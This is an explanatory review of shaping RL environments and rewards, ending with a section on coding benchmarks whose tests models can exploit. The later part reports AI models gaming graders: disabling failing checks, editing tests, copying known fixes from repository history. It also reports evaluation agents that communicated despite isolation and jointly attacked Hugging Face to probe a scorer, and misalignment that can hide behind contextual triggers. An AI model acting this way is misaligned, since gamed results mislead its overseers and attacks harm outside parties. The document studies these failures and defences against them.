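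Even choosing random starting positions can require a trick that suits only one task. Randomly changing the pose of a four-legged robot on rough ground often puts its feet inside the ground, so engineers start the robot on a small flat patch and let it walk off. To get a random pile of objects, they drop the objects from a height.

Park and colleagues describe the search for a good shaping f as an optimisation on two levels:

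- **Inner level:** train a policy π_f in the shaped environment.
- **Outer level:** choose the f whose policy π_f scores highest in the original, unshaped environment.

A shaping may change which policy is best in training, as the bonus for the bicycle did, but the outer level rejects it if the resulting policy does badly at the real task. This approach extends Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem from the reward to the whole environment, and the best choice again depends on the learner. Park and colleagues recommend keeping the sample environments that guide the shaping separate from those used in the test, so that the shaping doesn't overfit.

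### Three robots with one choice removed at a time

Park and colleagues measured how much each design choice matters for three robots from IsaacGymEnvs: a humanoid, a hand that manipulates an object, and Anymal, a four-legged robot. They returned one choice at a time to its unshaped form, trained a new policy, and scored it in a fully unshaped environment. Scores are comparable only within a column.

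| Training environment | Humanoid | Hand | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shaped | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| Unshaped actions (raw motor torques) | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| Unshaped observations (the entire simulator state) | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| No early termination (only a time limit) | 705 | 0 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |
| Single goal state | – | 141,155 | −2,516 |

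For the humanoid, the reward matters less than most of the other choices. A sparse reward lowers the score by 31 per cent, while unshaped actions, unshaped observations or no early termination each lower it by more than 90 per cent. For the hand, training fails with a sparse reward, but it also fails if either early termination or the variety of starting states is removed.

Most of these losses probably occur because learning is slower or fails, not because the best possible policy is worse. The humanoid's shaped actions are just scaled motor torques, so a policy could in principle produce the same movements without the scaling. Similarly, the full simulator state includes the information engineers use to build the shaped observations, but it also includes much that is irrelevant, and the network has to learn which parts to use.

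The hand scores 141,155 with a single goal, more than three times its fully shaped score. By Park and colleagues' definition, an unshaped environment has a single goal, so an agent that trains on many goals presumably spends most of its time on goals that the test doesn't include. A test with many goals might reverse the result. The mismatch between training and test goals can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anymal does far worse when it trains on a single goal.

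Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improves training for all three robots, but Anymal scores 2 points better without it. They report one number per setting and no margins of error, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

### When the choices interact

The losses in the table don't measure how much each choice contributes to the total. The humanoid's five losses add up to 26,026, more than three times the score there was to lose. This happens when several choices are each necessary. Made-up scores for two choices show the problem:

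| | Unshaped observations | Shaped observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse reward** | 20 | 10 |
| **Shaped reward** | 10 | 90 |

Removing either kind of shaping lowers the score from 90 to 10, but removing both lowers it only to 20. Conversely, if an early termination and a penalty both discourage falling, removing either one may have little effect, so each will look unimportant even though the robot needs one of them. Six choices, each shaped or unshaped, give 64 combinations, and removing the shaping from one choice at a time tests only seven of them, including the fully shaped one.

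Interactions also make it harder to find a good shaping. In the made-up example, either change alone lowers the score from 20, so a designer who changes one thing at a time never reaches 90. Park and colleagues found this problem for all three robots. They simulated a search that improved the observations, then the actions, then the reward and so on, and could switch to the human-made version of each. The search could get stuck at combinations that were worse than the best but that no single change would improve. Escaping them would have required changing two to four choices at once.

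### Automating the reward alone

Most attempts to automate this work have changed only the reward. The best-known is Eureka (Ma et al., 2023). It uses the loop described earlier, in which a language model repeatedly revises the best reward it has written so far.

In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with a recent Claude Opus model on four tasks for simulated robot arms and hands. They compared it with REvolve, a later system of the same kind, and with their own system, HARBOR. All three used the same language model, time budget, observations and actions, so only the reward design differed. The last column shows how HARBOR did when it also had to build the task in another simulator, MJLab.

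| Task | Eureka | REvolve | HARBOR | HARBOR in MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 0% | 0% | 88.5% | 22.1% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 0% | 36.3% | 93.9% | 12.2% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 99.7% | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 0% |

A strong language model was therefore not enough for the two harder tasks. In the drawer task, HARBOR and REvolve used feedback about the robot's behaviour to detect that the robot wasn't lifting the object high enough and was hitting the drawer, faults that Eureka missed. For stacking, HARBOR used advice that people had written in advance to build a reward in stages, each starting only after the robot completes the one before. HARBOR's lead thus comes partly from human knowledge. On a simpler task, its reward-writing stage succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with its stored templates and advice, and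 in 2 of 10 without them.

Li and colleagues attribute most of the failures in MJLab to the simulated physics, because HARBOR couldn't find settings that gave stable control of the robot. The simulator also affected how well policies transferred to real robots. Policies for lifting the box succeeded every time in both MJLab and IsaacLab, the simulator used for the other columns. On a real robot, the IsaacLab policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the MJLab policy in 2 of 10.

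### Why written rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong with rewards that language models write. In DoorKey, one of its grid worlds, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the agent received a reward only at the goal, it succeeded in 2.3 per cent of episodes. With rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, the average success rate was 58.3 per cent, but some rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. One gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, much as the bicycle had. Others used the wrong numbers for actions.

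Wang and colleagues then added a repair loop. After a short training run, a program checks for warning signs, such as a high reward with a low success rate, and the language model revises its code. The loop raised the success rate to 97.6 per cent in DoorKey and from 31.2 to 86.7 per cent in KeyCorridor, another grid task. A reward written by hand reached 29.2 per cent in KeyCorridor.

Much of this gain may come from better instructions rather than from the revisions. Only the repair loop's prompt included a list of common mistakes. In a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave both methods this list and a full description of the task's code. Across three language models and two tasks, revising the reward changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

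The loop also failed on simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks have no success condition, so the software recorded a success rate of zero. The program misclassified high reward with zero success as reward hacking, and the language model then removed useful parts of the reward. Correcting this error didn't reliably improve results. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the corrected loop reached an average return of 472, compared with 453 for the standard reward. Training on the standard reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 gave 882, so the robot mainly needed more training.

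### Using a language model's judgement as a potential

A language model's mistakes are less dangerous if they can affect only the potential in potential-based shaping. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed pairs of pictures of a simulated robot to a model that reads both images and text, and asked it which picture was closer to the goal. They trained a second network to predict these preferences, used its output as the potential, and added the resulting shaping reward to a sparse reward for reaching the goal. They compared this with RL-VLM-F, an existing method that adds the network's output directly to the reward.

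Potential-based shaping sped up learning in all five tasks of the main comparison. The direct method did about as well in two but interfered with learning in the other three: pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch. The labels were often wrong. They were right 59 per cent of the time for the button and no better than chance for opening a drawer or a door. In four of the seven tasks, the model chose whichever picture came second at least 80 per cent of the time.

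Even when the labels were no more accurate than chance, the shaped agents did slightly better than agents with only the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial labeller that was always wrong. The agent learned more slowly at first, but it still learned to open the door. The shaping theorem would suggest this result, since Müller and Kudenko note that its guarantee also covers potentials that change throughout training, as this one does.

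### Searching for the reward and the environment together

If the choices interact, searching for them together seems natural. Park and colleagues tested this with Eureka on Anymal, using GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates. The human design scored 0.973 out of 1 for how closely the robot followed its commands.

| What Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
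| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

Eureka matched the human design when it changed one part and people had already shaped the rest, but it did much worse when it changed two parts. The larger search space still included the human design, so the search missed a good combination. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these results may be weak evidence about current ones.

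Newer systems write several parts of the training setup. In *AURA* (2025), a language model writes a reward and random variations in friction, body mass and terrain for each stage of training. In *Agent^2* (2025), a language model designs the observations and then chooses actions to suit them. *HARBOR* builds the simulated task as well as the reward, but Li and colleagues didn't compare designing both with designing only the reward.

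In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) compared a search that could change both the reward and the observations with one that could change only the reward and one that could change only the observations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 30 candidates in each search, and the learning algorithm stayed fixed. The researchers then retrained the best candidate from each search ten times.

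In a grid task where the agent had to place one object next to another, the joint search reached 99 per cent success and the reward search 19 per cent. In a harder task with several rooms, the joint search reached 85 per cent and the reward search 1 per cent. The standard observations showed the agent a small patch of the grid but didn't include how objects related to each other, and a better reward couldn't make up for that. For a robot arm that had to follow a moving target, the reward search did better, with 70 per cent success against 45 per cent for the joint search. The raw observations were sufficient for this task, and changing only the observations gave 0 per cent because the reward was too sparse to learn from.

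Jaswal and colleagues conclude that only the joint search avoided complete failure on every one of their five tasks. This is useful when a designer doesn't know which part is the obstacle, but the results come from one search per task. When they repeated the joint search five times on the task with several rooms, two searches found good designs and three stayed below 10 per cent. Their reported result for this task appears to come from the best of the five.

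Choosing the best of 30 candidates also makes a search look better than it is. The joint design for the robot arm averaged 67 per cent over three training runs during the search, but only 45 per cent over ten new ones. In principle, a joint search can always do at least as well as a reward search, because it can leave the observations unchanged. With only 30 candidates, though, it may use too many of them on changes the task doesn't need. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the arm did worse because its sets of observations were unnecessarily large.

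Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, searched for a reward and a body shape for the robot together. Designing both scored higher than designing only the reward on all eight tasks, and higher than designing only the body on seven. But their score divides performance, such as distance travelled, by the volume of the body, so a search can raise it by making the robot smaller. In their main comparison, the jointly designed Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, scored about 40 times as high as one for which Eureka had designed only the reward. It covered 136 units of distance, compared with 258 for Eureka's, and the figures imply that its body had about 1/77 of the volume.

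Measured by distance or height alone, the joint design still beat Eureka's in the other seven tasks. But these gains don't show that joint shaping helps a given robot learn, because Fang and colleagues test each policy in its new body, whereas Park and colleagues' scheme tests without the shaping.

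## Coding tasks with exploitable tests: repairing the reward, the environment or the instructions

A grader that runs tests on a language model's bug fixes can pass incorrect fixes and reject correct ones. Designers have tried to address both errors by changing the reward, the rest of the environment or the instructions in the prompt.

### Work that passes without solving the task

Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. One said that a high reward must mean the model solved the task, and another said that a grader needs many rounds of checking to meet that standard. Barber and Denain add that robustness remains a top priority even though models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year.

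Hamin and Edelman looked for such cases in past test runs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards institute NIST that evaluates AI models. They sort them into two types:

- **Solution contamination:** the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a newer version of the code in which someone has already fixed the bug.
- **Grader gaming:** the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by switching off the check that fails.

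CAISI's *Background* counts a model's behavior as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, without requiring anyone to establish whether the model understood that it was cheating.

Successful cheating was rare on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. At least 0.1 per cent of runs succeeded through solution contamination and at least 0.2 per cent through grader gaming. On a cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8 per cent of runs succeeded by overloading the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

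Newer models may cheat far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-software company Cursor, Jain used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. The auditor classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. This rate isn't directly comparable with CAISI's figures, which come from older models and a different benchmark, and for which people confirmed each case.

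When a model copies a known fix, the code works, so it should pass the tests. But the score no longer measures the ability to fix bugs, and training on this reward would reinforce looking up answers.

Tests can also pass code that works but is badly written. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites experiments by the evaluation organisation METR in which models with high scores on test-based benchmarks often wrote changes that the projects' maintainers wouldn't have accepted.

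### Correct work that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or problem description in 59.4 per cent of cases.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated detail of the implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions |
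| Tests check behaviour the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original change fixed three issues, and the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the share of faulty problems is probably higher among them than in the benchmark as a whole. About 82 of them were faulty. If the 362 problems that OpenAI did not choose were all sound, 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty.

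OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these have tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass. This was the issue human reviewers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for OpenAI's automated review.

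A test that requires a detail missing from the task description can favour models that have memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't specify, but the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

### How one error makes the other worse

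Tests that reject correct work can make an exploit more attractive. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's honest attempts at a repair are correct, but the tests accept only 40 per cent of correct repairs. An honest attempt then passes 32 per cent of the time. If an exploit passes 50 per cent of the time, exploiting is the better policy. If the tests are fixed to accept every correct repair, honest attempts pass 80 per cent of the time and become the better policy, even if the exploit still passes 50 per cent of the time.

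GRPO can strengthen this effect. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven correct repairs and one successful exploit. If all the repairs pass the tests, every attempt gets the same reward and the group has no effect on training. If the repairs fail, the exploit gets a weight of +2.65 and each repair gets −0.38, so training makes the exploit more likely and the repairs less likely.

Impossible tasks are an extreme case, because honest work never passes the tests. CAISI cites a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

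Impossible tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, were communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those whose tasks had turned out to be impossible.

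The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed.

Because the transcripts were so long, METR's investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The incident also happened during an evaluation, so it can't show which training rewards led the agents to behave this way.

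### Better tests and partial credit

Better tests can reduce both kinds of error. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding hidden tests that check different values from the visible ones, so that code that only returns the visible answers fails. To accept more correct work, tests should check what the code does without requiring a particular function name. Improving tests takes a lot of work. OpenAI needed several large rounds of human review just to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

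Giving partial credit for each test passed, instead of rewarding only a full pass, may not help. It can distinguish between failed attempts only when some pass more tests than others. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, examined 48 SWE-bench problems, each with a fix confined to one file. Two-thirds had only one failing test, so partial credit would have been the same as the original reward. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and never got any of the failing tests to pass.

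### Penalties for specific actions

Li and Shi mainly propose keeping the outcome reward and adding penalties for bad actions along the way. A program checks each action against fixed rules. It subtracts λ for a forbidden action, such as running a destructive command or editing a test file, and adds β for a compliant one, such as running the tests. The algorithm normalises these path rewards separately from the outcome reward and applies each one to the action that triggered it.

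The path rewards can provide a signal when all attempts fail. In a simplified version, let O be the reward for the outcome and Φ the score for the path. If the total reward is O + βΦ, its variance within a group is

Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the only variance left in the reward is β²Var(Φ). Wang's household agents learned in the same way from a reward for good predictions, until that reward dominated their training. It therefore matters a great deal which behavior the path reward reinforces.

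Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by running commands on a computer. The table gives averages over five runs for each reward.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

Penalties reduced violations by more than 80 per cent, and the model did more useful work instead of becoming passive. Its success rate differed between the two rewards by no more than it varied between runs. But the model rarely succeeded with either reward, so the experiment can't show whether penalties would lower the success rate of a more capable model.

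Li and Shi give four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can identify, not a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.
2. Keep the outcome reward, so that the agent has a reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the agent should take instead.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes that action during training, if necessary by giving it demonstrations, and that it can't earn the credit by faking compliance.

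Ignoring the second rule leads to what they call the inaction trap. When they trained a model to prove theorems using only a penalty for invalid steps, its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress, still without an outcome reward, prevented this drop in one run out of three. Che and colleagues' models similarly stopped answering questions when the penalty for wrong answers was too large.

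The penalties helped less on harder tasks. On software repair, an 8-billion-parameter model solved almost no tasks with either reward. With path rewards, it ran more tests and made fewer untested edits, but some of this was inevitable because the model was rewarded for running tests. On airline customer service, general rules made the model stop acting. Rules based on the airline's policy avoided this, but they never beat the outcome reward alone, because the hard part was working out what each customer wanted.

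Replacing the fixed rules with the model's own judgement also failed. In another customer-service test, the model's judgement caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of actions. Training on it left 0.94 violations per episode and an average success rate of zero, compared with 0.38 violations and 33 per cent success with fixed rules. Li and Shi call the fixed rules decisive in every run, but the spread they report for success is consistent with one run succeeding completely and the other two failing.

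Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls for its customers. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, experiments and writing under the authors' direction. Independent replication would therefore be particularly useful.

The main difficulty with exploitable tests is that a designer has to anticipate each exploit and be able to detect it. For example, a penalty for editing test files doesn't stop a model from writing code that works only on the values the tests check.

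### Removing the answer from the environment

Cursor's study changed the environment but kept the same tests. Before each attempt, the software removed the repository's history, which can contain the later fix, and restored it only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except for downloading software packages.

| Model and benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
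| Composer 2.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer is Cursor's own model. The older Opus 4.6 also lost less than 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved many of the SWE-Bench Pro problems whose fixes it copied. If 63 per cent of its successes came from retrieved fixes, they account for about 55 of its 87 points, but restricting internet access lowered its score by only 14 points. This suggests that it could have solved roughly three-quarters of those problems without the answer. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

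Leaving an answer in a training environment does more damage, because the model learns to look for it. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a reinforcement learning run in which a model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent. The model had found reference solutions in repository histories that the designers had forgotten to remove.

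Evaluators now commonly restrict what agents can access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that benchmark without a network connection and with the repository's later history deleted. CAISI runs coding evaluations offline but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install packages and visit approved websites, because those agents have legitimate reasons to do so.

Restrictions can also make training less realistic. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W warns that if an environment hides actions that will be available in real use, the model may never discover an important ability. A programmer can normally read a project's history and search the web, so a model trained without either gets no practice using them properly.

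### Changing the instructions

A clearer prompt can fix some grader errors without changing the tests. If the tests import a function by name, the designer can put that name in the prompt, and correct repairs that use it will pass.

The designer can also state what isn't allowed. CAISI found that its old prompts were too loose in some places and too strict in others. One prompt forbade looking up any extra details about a software vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the software's source code. The new prompt allows models to inspect the code but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability. It also says that crashing the server by other means will count as failure. CAISI recommends enforcing such rules by reviewing transcripts, because otherwise models that ignore the rules can score higher than models that follow them.

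Even an instruction that doesn't mention cheating can affect how often models cheat. In Cursor's study, models made more attempts to cheat when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) tested an instruction telling the model that exploits were acceptable. Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in other situations. The instruction changed how the model generalised from learning to exploit, although the reward stayed the same.

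To see why permission could matter, suppose honest work fails the tests and an exploit passes. One policy follows the designer's wishes, and the other does whatever passes the tests.

| Policy | Reward if the designer doesn't want exploits | Reward if the prompt allows exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the designer's wishes | 0 | 1 |
| Do whatever passes | 1 | 1 |

When the instructions permit the exploit, obedient and disobedient policies both use it and earn the same reward, so training no longer favours disobedience as it does without permission. As in CoinRun, the reward alone doesn't determine which policy the model learns, but here the designer has made the rewards equal on purpose. By this reasoning, forbidding exploits without enforcing the rule could make matters worse, because only a disobedient model would earn the reward.

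Giving the model permission to exploit the tests doesn't reduce the reward for doing so, so a designer should expect the model to keep exploiting them in training. Any benefit would be in how the model behaves elsewhere.

Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and two papers with that name report that asking for a bad trait in training can suppress it later. In a February 2026 post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and nielsrolf questioned how to interpret such results. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. For example, a model might learn to misbehave only when the prompt resembles the one used in training, so it would look safe in an ordinary test without such a prompt. To check for this, researchers would also have to test the model with prompts similar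 to those from training.

### Which repair fits which cause

| Cause | What can fix it | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too weak to catch a false repair | Stronger or hidden tests | Removing the repository's history |
| The model can find the known solution | Removing the history and restricting the internet | Better tests, because the copied code is correct |
| The tests require an unstated detail | Looser tests, or a clearer prompt | Penalties for forbidden actions |
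| The task is impossible | Correcting or removing the task | A stricter grader |
| A harmful action doesn't affect the outcome | A penalty for the action, or an environment that prevents it | Better tests of the outcome |

Better tests and penalties change how much reward each behaviour gets, and therefore which behaviour is best. Removing the known solution from the environment makes copying it impossible, without changing the reward for any other behaviour. Telling the model that it may exploit the tests changes neither the tests nor the available exploits, so the best behaviour in training can stay the same while the model's behaviour in new situations changes.

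Sometimes it makes no practical difference whether we call a fault a reward problem or an environment problem. On SWE-bench Verified, the software restores any edited tests before grading. We could call the same code a change to the environment, because the model's edits no longer last, or a change to the reward, because the grader now uses the original tests.

In its first audit, OpenAI called tests that check unstated behaviour "wide" tests, which places the fault in the grader. In its second, it called the same category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the instructions. The mismatch is between the prompt and the tests, so changing either one can remove it, but adding the missing requirements to the prompt gives the model more work than removing the extra tests does.

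Other labels depend on how people define the environment. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, calls the whole simulated system a "harness". Auriel W's list of harness failures includes a reward that checks only whether tests pass and a simulated customer database that returns outdated information. Both are environment problems under the textbook's definition, which includes the reward in the environment. If we count the grader as part of the reward instead, only the outdated database is an environment problem.

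The distinction matters in practice when a designer can change only one part. A company that buys a finished environment may be able to replace the grader but not the repository. To deal with copied solutions, it could use a grader that reads the whole transcript and fails any attempt that looked up the answer. This works only when the grader detects the copying, whereas removing the answer requires no detection.
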